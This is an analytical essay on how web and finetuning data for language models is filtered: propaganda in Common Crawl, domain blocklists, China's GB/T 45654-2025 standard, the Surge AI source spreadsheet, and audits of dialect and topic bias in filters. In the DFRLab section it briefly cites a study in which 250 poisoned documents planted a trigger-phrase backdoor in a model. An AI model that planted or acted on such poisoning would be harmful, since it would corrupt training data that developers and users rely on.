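In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) searched Common Crawl for 326 domains of Chinese government websites, state media and other sites that follow China's information controls, and found pages from 325. A single page was enough for a domain to count, so this result doesn't show how much text came from these sites. Waight and colleagues found that pages from Chinese government and court domains make up 1.65% of the Chinese pages in another dataset, CulturaX, about 41 times as many as come from Wikipedia.

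Articles from the Pravda network entered Common Crawl more recently. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a complete directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. Still, 40,000 pages is a tiny number compared with the about two billion in each of Common Crawl's monthly releases.

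DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. Its method was to give a model the opening of an article and see whether the model continued it word for word, which requires a large model without chat training. The one it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. Tests on older propaganda gave mixed results:

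- Llama reproduced a 2023 RT article about alleged American biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms. Those pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive contains only empty shells.

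DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". Its own results don't support that much confidence, because its tests did not show a model reciting articles from Reliable Russian News, even though the site was in the archive. DFRLab also cites a 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but the models in that study learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is different from changing their account of a war. But a model can learn from an article without being able to recite it, so the failed tests do not prove that the pages had no effect.

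### What a domain list misses

Blocking domains works best against a network like Pravda, which publishes its articles on its own sites. Almost everything on those sites is available elsewhere, so a developer loses little by removing them. The main difficulty is that the operators can register new domains faster than a blocklist's maintainers find them. A developer should therefore use a version of the list compiled after the crawl, when researchers have had time to identify the sites.

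Against Chinese state text, a domain list does much less. Waight and colleagues compared the addresses of matched pages with Chinese government domains and with 3,383 Chinese news websites, including commercial ones. Only 12.2% of the matched pages came from any of them. Blocking them all would have removed 7.64% of the Chinese pages in CulturaX and left nearly seven-eighths of the matches in place. By the same figures, only about one in 38 of the removed pages would have been a match. (The list of sites is incomplete, so the true share of matches on such sites is probably somewhat higher. Some of the other removed pages would also be state text of a kind the researchers did not try to match.)

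The rest of the matches are scattered over the Chinese web. The ten sites with the most matched pages include a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Often only part of a page overlaps with a state article, and official phrases have become a standard way to write about politics. State media text also leaves China through press releases. DFRLab found that Llama could reproduce a press release about an Iraq War documentary by the state broadcaster CGTN. The release had circulated through a release service, so blocking CGTN's own domain would not have excluded it.

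Matching text instead of addresses would catch more copies. A developer could repeat Study 1 and remove passages that overlap with known state articles, wherever they appear. This requires a large collection of such articles, which exists for China but perhaps not for most other countries. Matching also makes mistakes. Two research assistants checked pairs with the weakest overlap that counted as a match, and one judged 85.6% of them to be copied text, while the other judged 94.8%. Nor can matching distinguish a newspaper that reprints a speech from a critic who quotes it at length.

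Neither method can restore what censors have deleted. Ahmed and colleagues asked chatbots the same questions in Simplified characters, used mainly in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people when asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, but described concentration camps and genocide when asked in Traditional characters. The questions had the same words and grammar, so translation cannot explain the difference, although differences of opinion between the places could. If censorship explains part of the difference, removing state newspapers would not be enough to correct it, because the remaining blogs and forums passed the same censors.

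### What a domain list removes by mistake

State outlets publish a lot besides propaganda, and a rule that excludes their domains would remove that material too. Li and colleagues' sample entries include a Qatari report on the draw for an English football cup and a South African item about a singer's new album.

Excluding state media also removes the record of what a government says. A model trained without Russian state media can still learn the Kremlin's position on Crimea from foreign newspapers, but only the parts they chose to quote. It would be less useful to historians, diplomats and journalists who need the official wording, and possibly to anyone who wants a model to recognise propaganda.

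The loss from excluding state media is greatest in languages with little other text. The last column below, the product of the two before it, estimates how much of each language's web text a developer would lose by excluding every outlet that Li and colleagues class as controlled.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
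| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| English (2025) | 0.19% | 93% | 0.2% |

These are shares of all pages, including shops and forums. The share of news pages lost must be considerably larger, but nobody has calculated it. A developer who excluded all state media, whether or not the state controls their content, would also lose the public broadcasters that supply much of the text in Nynorsk and Scottish Gaelic.

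The label "controlled" is a judgment, and it can change suddenly. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. That changed the category of about 9.2 million English pages in the dataset, including articles published when the agency was rated independent. Radio Free Asia has long published in Uyghur, so a rule meant to protect Uyghur readers from Beijing's outlets could also remove one of the main sources that contradict those outlets.

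A developer could instead keep state media and limit its weight, or add text from the other side. The only related evidence comes from a test of retrieval-augmented generation, in which Li and colleagues asked four older models which country a disputed territory belongs to. When the models could draw on the state media of all the claimants, their answers varied less between languages than when they used only one country's outlets. But the answers were not more accurate, since they also agreed less with Wikipedia.

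### Filtering the answer instead

Retrieval is also where NewsGuard proposes to deal with propaganda. It described two filters in December 2025, and both work after training.

The publisher filter bars repeat sources of false claims and outlets tied to "adversarial influence operations" by foreign governments. The claim filter compares the user's question and the chatbot's answer with NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims. If either matches an entry, the chatbot receives NewsGuard's correction and uses it to write the answer. This filter can catch a falsehood from an unlisted site, provided the falsehood is in the catalogue.

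The evidence comes from NewsGuard's own test. Its analysts wrote 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations and gave them to ten leading chatbots, which repeated the claims 20% of the time. NewsGuard's system, a commercial model with both filters, repeated none.

The result is encouraging, but the test was small and clearly favored the filters. Zero failures in 30 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. NewsGuard tracks Russian false claims for its catalogue, so the test probably measured whether the system could find existing entries. A fairer test would use claims that NewsGuard had not yet catalogued. The company also compared its system with other companies' chatbots instead of running one model with and without each filter, so it's unclear which filter prevented the failures, or whether the underlying model was simply better.

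Filtering answers instead of training data lets a company correct a mistake the same day, and the model keeps its knowledge of what governments say. But the publisher filter does nothing about claims the model learned in pretraining. The label "adversarial" also depends on point of view, because countries have different adversaries.

### A rule made by a state

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 uses a numerical test to exclude whole sources (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It is based on a February 2024 technical document and a May 2024 draft standard, and it took effect on November 1, 2025. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, but officials use it when they register and test AI services that can shape public opinion.

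Clause 4.1.1 requires a company to assess a random sample of a source's content before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it must sample again and apply the same limit before training. A note defines a source as a domain name, a data provider, an open dataset "or the like", so for websites the clause works as a rule for building a domain blocklist.

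Another note explains "illegal and unhealthy" by reference to 29 types of risk in an appendix. They fall into four groups:

- **Violations of "socialist core values"** (8 types), such as inciting subversion of state power, undermining national unity, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity, and spreading false and harmful information
- **Discrimination** (9 types), for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age
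- **Commercial violations** (5 types), such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
- **Violations of other people's rights** (7 types), such as defamation and breaches of privacy

Many developers elsewhere would accept much of this list, but the political items are more contentious. If a reviewer decides that seven of an overseas Chinese-language newspaper's 100 articles harm the national image, the company must exclude all 100. An American developer who blocks Chinese state media and a Chinese company that applies this clause could produce nearly opposite corpora, and both could say they were protecting users from harmful information.

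The standard also requires "reasonably" combining domestic and foreign sources but gives no ratio. It counts Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that models developed in China refused more of 145 political questions than foreign models did, and gave shorter and less accurate answers. But China also regulates what models may answer, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference, if any, comes from the data rules.

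### Why a small sample can't settle a 5% limit

Neither Clause 4.1.1 nor its assessment method sets a sample size for a source, even though a small sample provides little evidence of whether a site is above or below 5%.

Suppose a company draws 100 pages at random from a news site and a reviewer flags eight, which is over the limit. The 95% confidence interval for the site's true rate runs from about 4% to 15%, so the site as a whole may still be within the limit.

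The company would wrongly exclude a site with a true rate of 4% in about 21% of such samples, because six or more pages would be flagged. It would wrongly keep a site with a true rate of 8% in about 18% of samples, because five or fewer would be flagged.

The number of pages needed to show that a site is over the limit is roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / (p − 0.05)²

where p is the share of sampled pages that the reviewer flagged. If p is 8%, the company needs about 200 pages. If p is 6%, it needs about 1,800. For 100,000 domains, even 200 pages each comes to 20 million pages, far too many to read.

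The standard therefore allows keyword searches and classifiers as well as manual checks, but the automated methods introduce errors that a larger sample can't correct. If a classifier wrongly flags 6% of harmless pages, a site with nothing illegal on it will show a rate of about 6%, and the more pages the company samples, the more certain the site is to fail. A news site that reports on terrorism or separatism would be especially at risk from a keyword search.

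A careful company could use the sample as a first screening. It could admit sites whose interval is entirely below 5%, exclude those entirely above it, and have people read more pages from the rest. The clause allows this but does not require it.

Private raters have the same problem and seldom mention it. Media Bias/Fact Check reviews at least five full stories from an outlet, and all five could be sound even if more than 40% of the outlet's stories are not. It also counts failed fact checks, which partly guards against this error.

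### Who decides, and who can object

The Chinese standard and a private list differ most in who sets the criteria and whether a developer can ignore them.

| | GB/T 45654-2025 | NewsGuard's ratings | A developer's unpublished list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | State bodies, with AI companies among the drafters | The rating company | The developer |
| Who judges a site | The AI company, by sampling | Analysts and editors | Staff or a classifier |
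| Criteria | 29 published types of risk, some of them political | Nine published criteria for journalism | Unknown to outsiders |
| Outside check | Assessors review at least 10% of the sampling records | Readers can examine a written explanation | None |
| Can a developer decline to use it? | Difficult for a public service in China | Yes | Yes |
| What an excluded site can do | Use a general complaints channel | Reply before publication, complain, and wait for a new review | Nothing, unless the developer offers a procedure |

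The Chinese rule has a stated limit and written criteria, and it requires companies to keep records that someone else examines, so on paper it is more orderly than an unpublished list. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the rule, doubts that its stricter measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. But the criteria shield the government from criticism, and companies cannot substitute their own. A newspaper excluded for harming the national image would have to complain to a company bound by the same rule.

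A private list affects any one site less, because another developer may not use it. That protection weakens when many developers copy the same list, as they have with UT1. It also depends on the site's owner finding out about the listing. The Chinese standard does not ensure that owners find out either, since it does not require a company to notify a website that it has failed the 5% test, and its complaint channels are for users and the public.

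## Source lists in finetuning

A website can pass every pretraining filter and still be absent from finetuning data, because developers and their contractors choose sources again at that stage. People who write example answers may get a list of sites they can copy from or cite, and people who judge answers may get rules about which sources to trust. When a model learns to use a search engine, the software that fetches pages may block some sites. When a developer has a language model write synthetic examples, which are practice questions and answers based on documents, somebody has to choose the documents.

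### Why a short list can matter more

Finetuning datasets are small, so a few sources can supply much of the text. *ClimateGPT* (2024) describes a family of models that answer questions about climate change. Its makers had 99 annotators with little climate expertise write 9,663 prompts and answers, and recommended that they work from approved sources. Each of these examples appeared about 15 times in training, so they made up 54% of the finetuning data. The makers also generated 57,609 synthetic examples from research papers and similar documents, but left them out because they did not consistently improve benchmark scores.

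A few people can have just as much influence. OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to answer questions using a text-based web browser. It learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between answers, and five contractors supplied around half of this data, according to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021).

Finetuning can also teach a model to favour certain sources, even if nobody intends it to. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with shopping results. The researchers replaced the real shop names with invented ones and trained three models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding the choice of the product that better met a customer's request. In 80% of the pairs, the better product carried the name of one particular shop. The researchers then offered the models pairs of products that met the request equally well.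 The models chose that shop's product 70–75% of the time, up from about 50% before training. When the better product carried each name equally often in training, the models stayed near 50%.

A source list could create the same kind of association, depending on which answers it covers. Suppose workers write the preferred answers using only permitted sites, while the rejected answers come from a model that can cite any site. A disallowed newspaper would then appear only in rejected answers, and training would make the model less likely to cite it. If both answers follow the list, the newspaper appears in neither, and comparing them would not directly train the model to avoid it.

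Preferences like these can outweigh content. Song and colleagues also studied the existing preferences of 12 models in shopping, hotel and scholarly searches. They looked at pairs where one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one. Models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a source they favoured and the better item came from a source they avoided. When the sources were reversed, they chose the worse item about 2% of the time.

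Nobody has shown how much of models' preference for certain sources comes from finetuning. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on equivalent news stories under different outlets' names. Models with strong preferences tended to favour the same outlets, perhaps because their training data came from much the same web pages, which would suggest the preferences come from pretraining. But two models built on the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, had markedly different preferences after different finetuning. Telling models to ignore the source mostly failed. Changing the training data worked better, at least for shops. Song and colleagues' three models initially chose Amazon over its rivals 54–63% of the time, and training on balanced pairs reduced this to 50–52%.

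### The Surge AI spreadsheet

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on a spreadsheet from the data-labelling company Surge AI. It listed the websites that gig workers should use, and those they should avoid, while helping to finetune Anthropic's models. Surge had accidentally left it on Google Drive, open to anyone with the link, and restricted access after the reporters asked for comment. *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) quotes the article and links to the copies of both lists that Business Insider published.

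The spreadsheet listed more than 120 permitted sites, including Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic. It also listed more than 50 disallowed sites, including The New York Times, Reddit, The Wall Street Journal, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Business Insider's copy of the permitted list is titled "Example Sites You Can Use". If workers saw that wording too, they may have been free to use sites on neither list.

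According to the extract in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, project documents said Surge's work aimed to make the AI sound more human, avoid "offensive" statements and cite documents more accurately. The citation aim makes the list more important, because workers teaching a model to cite also show it which sources to use.

Anthropic said a vendor had created the document without its involvement. It said it had not known about the document until that day and could not validate the contents. Surge declined to comment on who had created the list, but said it took data security seriously and was looking into the matter. If Anthropic's account is correct, a contractor decided which websites would inform part of Claude's training, and Anthropic had no chance to review the decision. It is unclear how many answers workers wrote under these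 rules, or which models were trained on them.

### Copyright or quality?

Tom's Guide considers licensing or copyright concerns the most likely reason for the lists, and notes that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its alleged use of Reddit's data. Reliability might explain why workers could use the New England Journal of Medicine but not Reddit, but it is hard to think of a standard of reliability that would admit Harvard and Cambridge University Press and reject Stanford and Wiley.

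Copyright does not fully explain the lists either. Many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the investment research company Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their data for AI training. A contractor who wanted to avoid all restricted text would have disallowed those sites too. One who worried mainly about lawsuits might have disallowed only sites whose owners seemed likely to sue, but this is a guess.

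Nakano and colleagues removed all links to Reddit and Quora from WebGPT's browser because the model might have copied answers from them. Most of its training questions came from Reddit, so it could have found existing answers there. The decision was not based on copyright or the quality of Reddit's answers.

Excluding a newspaper changes what the model learns from, whether the contractor distrusts the newspaper or fears its lawyers. If a newspaper reveals that a hospital hid deaths after surgery, a worker who may not use the newspaper might write an answer about the hospital from the hospital's own website. The model would then learn from an answer that omits the deaths.

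The motive does affect how a developer can fix the problem. A licence would remove a copyright concern but would not make an unreliable site reliable. Copyright also protects wording rather than facts, so a worker could often read the newspaper, state the facts in new words and cite it. A list that only sorts sites into "use" and "avoid" does not allow for this. It could also lead the people who judge answers to mark down a correct answer because it cites a newspaper marked "avoid" only for legal reasons.

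*ClimateGPT* explains its choice of sources more openly. Its makers approved sources both because they were trustworthy and to avoid copyright problems. The annotators started with research papers and technical sections of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but struggled to understand them, so the makers switched to the IPCC's summaries and to government websites, such as those of NASA, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Parliament. These annotators, who produced more than half of the finetuning data, therefore had mostly official summaries to work from.

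A crawler opt-out offers little protection against human copying. Anthropic tells site owners that restricting its ClaudeBot crawler signals that their future material should be excluded from its training datasets. But a worker who copies a paragraph from a browser never sees the site's robots.txt file. The opt-out would help only if somebody also applied it to the workers' list.

### Which institutions are on the permitted list

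Price, beSpacific and Tom's Guide between them name 13 of the permitted sites.

| Type of institution | Permitted sites named |
|---|---|
| Universities | Harvard, Yale, Northwestern, Chicago, Cornell |
| Medicine | New England Journal of Medicine, Mayo Clinic, National Institutes of Health |
| Finance | Bloomberg, Morningstar |
| Public records | US National Archives, a list of UN treaties |
| Academic publishing | Cambridge University Press |

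Eleven of the 13 are American, one is British and one is international. The UN treaties are the only entry not mainly in English. All 13 are established institutions, and none is a patients' group, a trade union or a local newspaper. Journalists probably picked names that their readers would recognise, so the other 100 or more entries may be more varied. Classifying every entry in the copies that Business Insider published would settle this. The full list includes ten US universities, about one entry in twelve.

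These sources are sensible for many questions. A worker who writes about drug doses should use a medical journal rather than a forum. The list is less suitable for questions about what it is like to live with an illness, about the law in Kenya, or about a dispute in which a university or bank is a party.

People who judge answers may apply a similar ranking. *CLINB* (2025), a benchmark for answers about climate change, gives 9 or 10 points for sources only to answers that rely overwhelmingly on peer-reviewed literature or reports from major scientific bodies, with the IPCC, *Nature* and the World Health Organization as examples. Its scoring rules class blogs, opinion pieces and non-scientific websites as unreliable. *CLINB* tests finished models, but a developer who used such rules to reward a model in training would teach it the same ranking.

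WebGPT's training depended on judgments about which sources to trust. Nakano and colleagues asked workers to rate how trustworthy each reference was and then decide whether it supported the answer's claims. Workers did not have to investigate independently whether a claim was true, which would have been difficult and subjective, so a false claim from a site they trusted could pass as supported. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure encourages a model to pick references that will convince the judges, and they do not expect everyone to agree with their decisions about trustworthiness.

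"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" also gives reasons to think that the rules helped. WebGPT answered questions based on common misconceptions more truthfully than GPT-3, and the paper credits this to the model's preference for reliable sources, which came partly from the researchers' instructions and partly from Bing's own filtering. However, the model still sometimes quoted highly unreliable sites on these questions, which were unlike most of its training questions.

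### Sites a model can open while it learns to search

Developers who train models to search seem to block sites mainly to prevent cheating. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) lists leaked benchmark answers as one challenge of training with online search. *Search2Skill* (2026) discards any page that contains the original question and also excludes sites that commonly host benchmarks, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The page check removes exact copies while losing little useful material. Blocking the sites can also stop reworded copies, but it deprives the model of all the software and documentation on GitHub.

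*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) publishes its whole blocklist. The researchers trained a small model to check claims against evidence on the web, and they blocked 29 fact-checking domains, including Snopes and PolitiFact, so that the model could not look up a professional verdict. Their matching rule is careful in some respects, such as blocking the fact-checking section of the news agency AFP but not the agency's main site. But it also blocks everything on poynter.org, the site of a journalism institute that publishes much besides fact checks. A separate rule blocks any URL that contains "/fact-check", which would include a news report at the invented address example.org/fact-checkers-lose-funding.

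The model could learn to avoid these sites even though blocking them, like RefinedWeb's exclusion of Wikipedia, was not a judgment on their quality. Its reward includes a small bonus for reaching a correct verdict with few searches and page visits, so a failed attempt to open Snopes would lower the bonus if it counts as a visit.

A less conspicuous rule in *OpenFC* may exclude more sites than the blocklist does. To keep the model from using hindsight, the search tool drops every page published after the claim and every page whose publication date it cannot determine. A charity or public agency that doesn't date its advice pages would disappear from the results without being on any list.

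The choice of search system can exclude sites in the same way. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes a model that searched ClueWeb22, a fixed snapshot of the web, during training and the live web afterwards. The model could not train on any site missing from the snapshot. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), some developers use simulated search engines instead of the web because real searches are expensive and return noisy results. These simulated engines draw on a language model's own knowledge, so the sites available in training depend on what that model learned in pretraining.

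### How little is public

Most of the documented rules come from research projects, some of which have no list of sites. *Aya Dataset* (2024), an open collection of finetuning examples in many languages, publishes four criteria for its annotators. One bars text written by other language models, but none mentions a website.

Much less is known about the commercial chatbots that most people use. Anthropic's *model training notice* describes finetuning in general terms, as a process that uses "carefully prepared examples, feedback and ratings from people". It does not identify the websites those people consulted. The Surge spreadsheet is far more specific, but it covers one contractor's work at one point in time, and the public learned of it only because somebody left a folder accessible to anyone.

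Contractors also work for more than one developer. Surge's workers supplied about three-quarters of the data for OpenAI's WebGPT, several years before the spreadsheet for Anthropic's models became public. There is no evidence that Surge used the same list for both companies, but a contractor that reused a list could leave the same gaps in competing models without either developer knowing.

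## Checking which people, languages and regions are removed

A developer can find out whether a filter removes more of some groups' pages than others' by comparing removal rates. This takes a copy of the pages from before the filter ran and a label that assigns each page to a group. The removal rate of group g is

R_g = pages from g that the filter removes / all pages from g

If a filter removes 300 of 1,000 pages from one region and 100 of 1,000 from another, the removal rates are 30% and 10%, so a page from the first region is three times as likely to be removed. When a filter removes nearly everything, as with the urban and rural school newspapers, this ratio can obscure a large difference, so an auditor should also compare the shares of pages kept.

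A filter can remove a larger share of one group's pages than another's without reacting to where the pages come from. For example, a hypothetical filter that removes 40% of shop pages and 10% of essays, whatever their region, will remove a larger share from a group with proportionally more shop pages and fewer essays.

| | Shop pages removed | Essays removed | All pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
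| Region A | 320 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 34% |
| Region B | 80 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 16% |

Region A loses more than twice as many pages only because it has more shop pages. Comparing shop pages with shop pages and essays with essays is called controlling for topic. An auditor can also control for length by comparing pages of similar length. To control for many characteristics at once, auditors use a regression.

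These controls help to explain a gap, but Region A's pages are still missing from the corpus. The controls can also point to a remedy, which here would be to change how the filter treats shops.

The labels are usually the weakest part of an audit, because few pages state who wrote them. The school newspaper study could use each school's ZIP code, but auditors of ordinary web pages have had to rely on dialect, on what site owners write about themselves, or on the people a page mentions. The three main audits that use such labels tested filters that work on individual pages or sentences, not domain blocklists.

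### The word list used for C4

C4, a corpus used to train the language model T5, was made from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. One cleaning step removed every page containing any word on the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Like UT1, the list was made for another setting, in this case to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

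*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version processed the same way but without the word list filter. The filter cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million (7.6%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed pages were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for those that remained.

One reason may be that a single listed word is enough to remove a page. If each word on a page has a probability p of being on the list, a page of n words is removed with probability

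1 − (1 − p)^n

If each word on a page has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering removal, the list removes about 2% of 200-word pages and 18% of 2,000-word pages, even if the pages cover the same subjects.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary to see what they were about. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The remaining 69% of pages were not all removed by mistake, because some of those clusters consisted of hate speech, which the list was also meant to catch.

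They also searched for 22 kinds of identity terms and measured how closely each was tied to removal, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(term and removed) / (P(term) × P(removed)) ]

A term's pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if the list removes pages with the term at the same rate as all pages. If the list removes 7.6% of all pages but 30.4% of those with the term, the second rate is 4 times the first and the PMI is log 4. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest PMI, above terms for race and ethnicity.

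Some of this is because pornography often uses the same terms. In a random sample of 50 documents, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages were therefore what the list was meant to remove, but the share of mistakes was similar to or higher than the 23% that Abadji and colleagues found among French pages marked by UT1's adult category.

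The best-known result concerns dialect. A classifier assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled.

| Variety of English | Removed by the word list | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web data with such lists. They argue that whether a word is offensive depends on the speaker and the context, and that the list includes a slur Black speakers have reclaimed.

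### How reliable are the dialect labels?

The classifier was trained to recognise language varieties from 60 million tweets, which its makers had matched by location to census figures on race, and tweets differ from web pages. For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of African American Language read 1,054 texts from C4 that the same classifier had labelled as African American. They found identifiable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was least confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. Of the texts in the filtered C4 that did have such features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be by a person.

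So 42% is a reasonable estimate of the removal rate for pages with a certain vocabulary, but the rate for African American writers could be higher or lower.

Page length probably doesn't explain the gap in removal rates. Short pages are less likely to contain a listed word, and in another corpus, RedPajama-v2, pages labelled African American were on average 35% shorter than pages labelled white. Rap lyrics are a more plausible explanation, but they can account for only a small part of the gap. In *Data Caricatures*, nearly 15% of the African American pages overlapped substantially with known lyrics before the word list was applied, and 12% did afterwards. The number of African American pages fell from 447,032 to 280,604. These figures imply that the list removed about half of the pages with lyrics and about 35% of the others. The 35% rate is still more than five times the rate for white-aligned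 pages, although the lyrics collection was incomplete, so some of the other pages may also have contained lyrics.

The same counts show that the word list is only a secondary reason the dialect is scarce in C4. About one page in 1,300 has the label, and without the list it would still have been only about one in 900. The rest of the shortage comes from the web pages that Common Crawl collects and from C4's other steps, including a strict English filter.

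Nor was the list useless. The native speakers judged a larger share of texts inappropriate for a model to generate in the unfiltered version than in the filtered one, although they still objected to 29% of the texts that remained. (They often disagreed with one another on this question, so the figure is rough.)

Newer filters don't use the word list, but most show a similar pattern. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on RedPajama-v2 pages, and 13 gave lower scores to pages labelled African American than to pages labelled white. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text. Part of the gap may be due to length rather than dialect, because many quality filters score longer pages higher and the pages labelled white were longer.

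### Where C4's pages were hosted

Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 random pages from C4 were hosted and found that 51.3% were in the United States. India, the Philippines, Pakistan and Nigeria each have tens of millions of English speakers, but India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%. For Nigeria, that works out to about 30 pages in the sample.

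This result shows what the corpus contains, not what the filters removed, though it is often cited as evidence of exclusion. The researchers did not look up hosting countries before filtering, so nobody can calculate a removal rate from these numbers. They also warn that many sites rent space in foreign data centres. A newspaper in Lagos that uses an American hosting company would count as American.

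### Ten filters and 10.3 million websites

Many sites have an "about" page that describes their owner. *AboutMe* uses these descriptions as labels, so it doesn't have to guess a writer's identity from their style. The researchers found 10.3 million hostnames with such a page in 24 Common Crawl snapshots and took one other page at random from each site. Software sorted the descriptions into 50 topics, separated individuals from organisations, and extracted occupations from phrases such as "I am a designer". It also identified a country for 63% of the sites, and in a hand-checked sample about 91% of its answers were correct.

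They then ran ten filters separately on the sampled pages. Five were quality models, including a rebuilt version of GPT-3's filter, and four were language identifiers. The tenth was the language model Gopher's set of rules on length, repetition and symbols, which RefinedWeb also used. The Gopher rules have fixed thresholds, so their removal rates are easy to compare.

| Label | Removed less often | Removed more often |
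|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law (19%) | Fashion (47%) |
| Occupation | Counsellors (16%) | Jewellery designers (42%) |
| Region | Northern Europe (26%) | Eastern Asia (31%) |
| Type of owner | Individuals (25.9%) | Organisations (28.3%) |

The gaps by topic and occupation are much larger than the gap by region. Many of them result from a rule that requires a page to have at least 50 words. It removed a third of the pages from fashion sites, which tend to show pictures with short captions. Photography and art sites also lost many pages. A model trained on the remaining pages has less text about jewellery to learn from, even though these rules don't target the subject.

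For the filters that score pages, the researchers simulated a lenient rule that removes only the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and a strict rule that keeps only the highest-scoring 10%. Under the lenient rule, GPT-3's filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. Under the strict rule, it kept 38% of correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers', nearly four times the average. A version of the filter trained only on pages that Reddit users had linked to kept 43% of game developers' pages. These results match the content of the reference corpora, in which news is common and home inspection advice is presumably rare.

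Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower. With GPT-3's filter, the correlation between an occupation's prestige and the average score of its pages was 0.22, so prestige accounts for only about 5% of the variation between occupations. The prestige ratings come from American surveys and may not fit other countries.

### Is it the region or the topic?

The Gopher rules remove a larger share of pages from Eastern Asia than from Northern Europe, and topic seems to explain part of this five-point gap. In Eastern Asia, 29% of the sites are about industrial products and equipment, and the rules remove 32% of pages on that topic worldwide. If the rules had removed the region's other pages at the average rate of about 28%, they would have removed roughly 29% of its pages overall. They actually removed 31%, so this topic accounts for perhaps a third of the region's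 gap from the average. Other topics may account for more.

Language filters show larger differences. CLD2, the language identifier used for The Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. To separate the possible causes, the researchers fitted a regression for each scored filter:

score = constant + topic + continent + individual or organisation + English-speaking country + b × log2(characters)

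With topic and length held constant, pages from Asia scored 0.15 standard deviations lower than pages from Africa, the baseline continent, on fastText, the language identifier used for RefinedWeb. European pages scored about the same as African ones. Asia had the lowest estimate of any continent on all four language identifiers, so topic alone cannot explain the results for Asian pages.

By contrast, scores from GPT-3's filter varied much more by topic than by region. With topic and length held constant, Asian and African pages scored the same, and European pages scored only 0.08 higher. Topics ranged from 0.57 below the baseline topic, art, to 0.41 above it. Developers should therefore look first at the language filter if they are worried about losing Asian sites, and at the quality classifier if they are worried about losing tradespeople's sites.

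These regressions explain between 1% and 18% of the variation in scores, so none of them predicts well whether a single page will be removed. Still, a small average difference in scores can lead to the removal of many pages if many scores lie close to the threshold.

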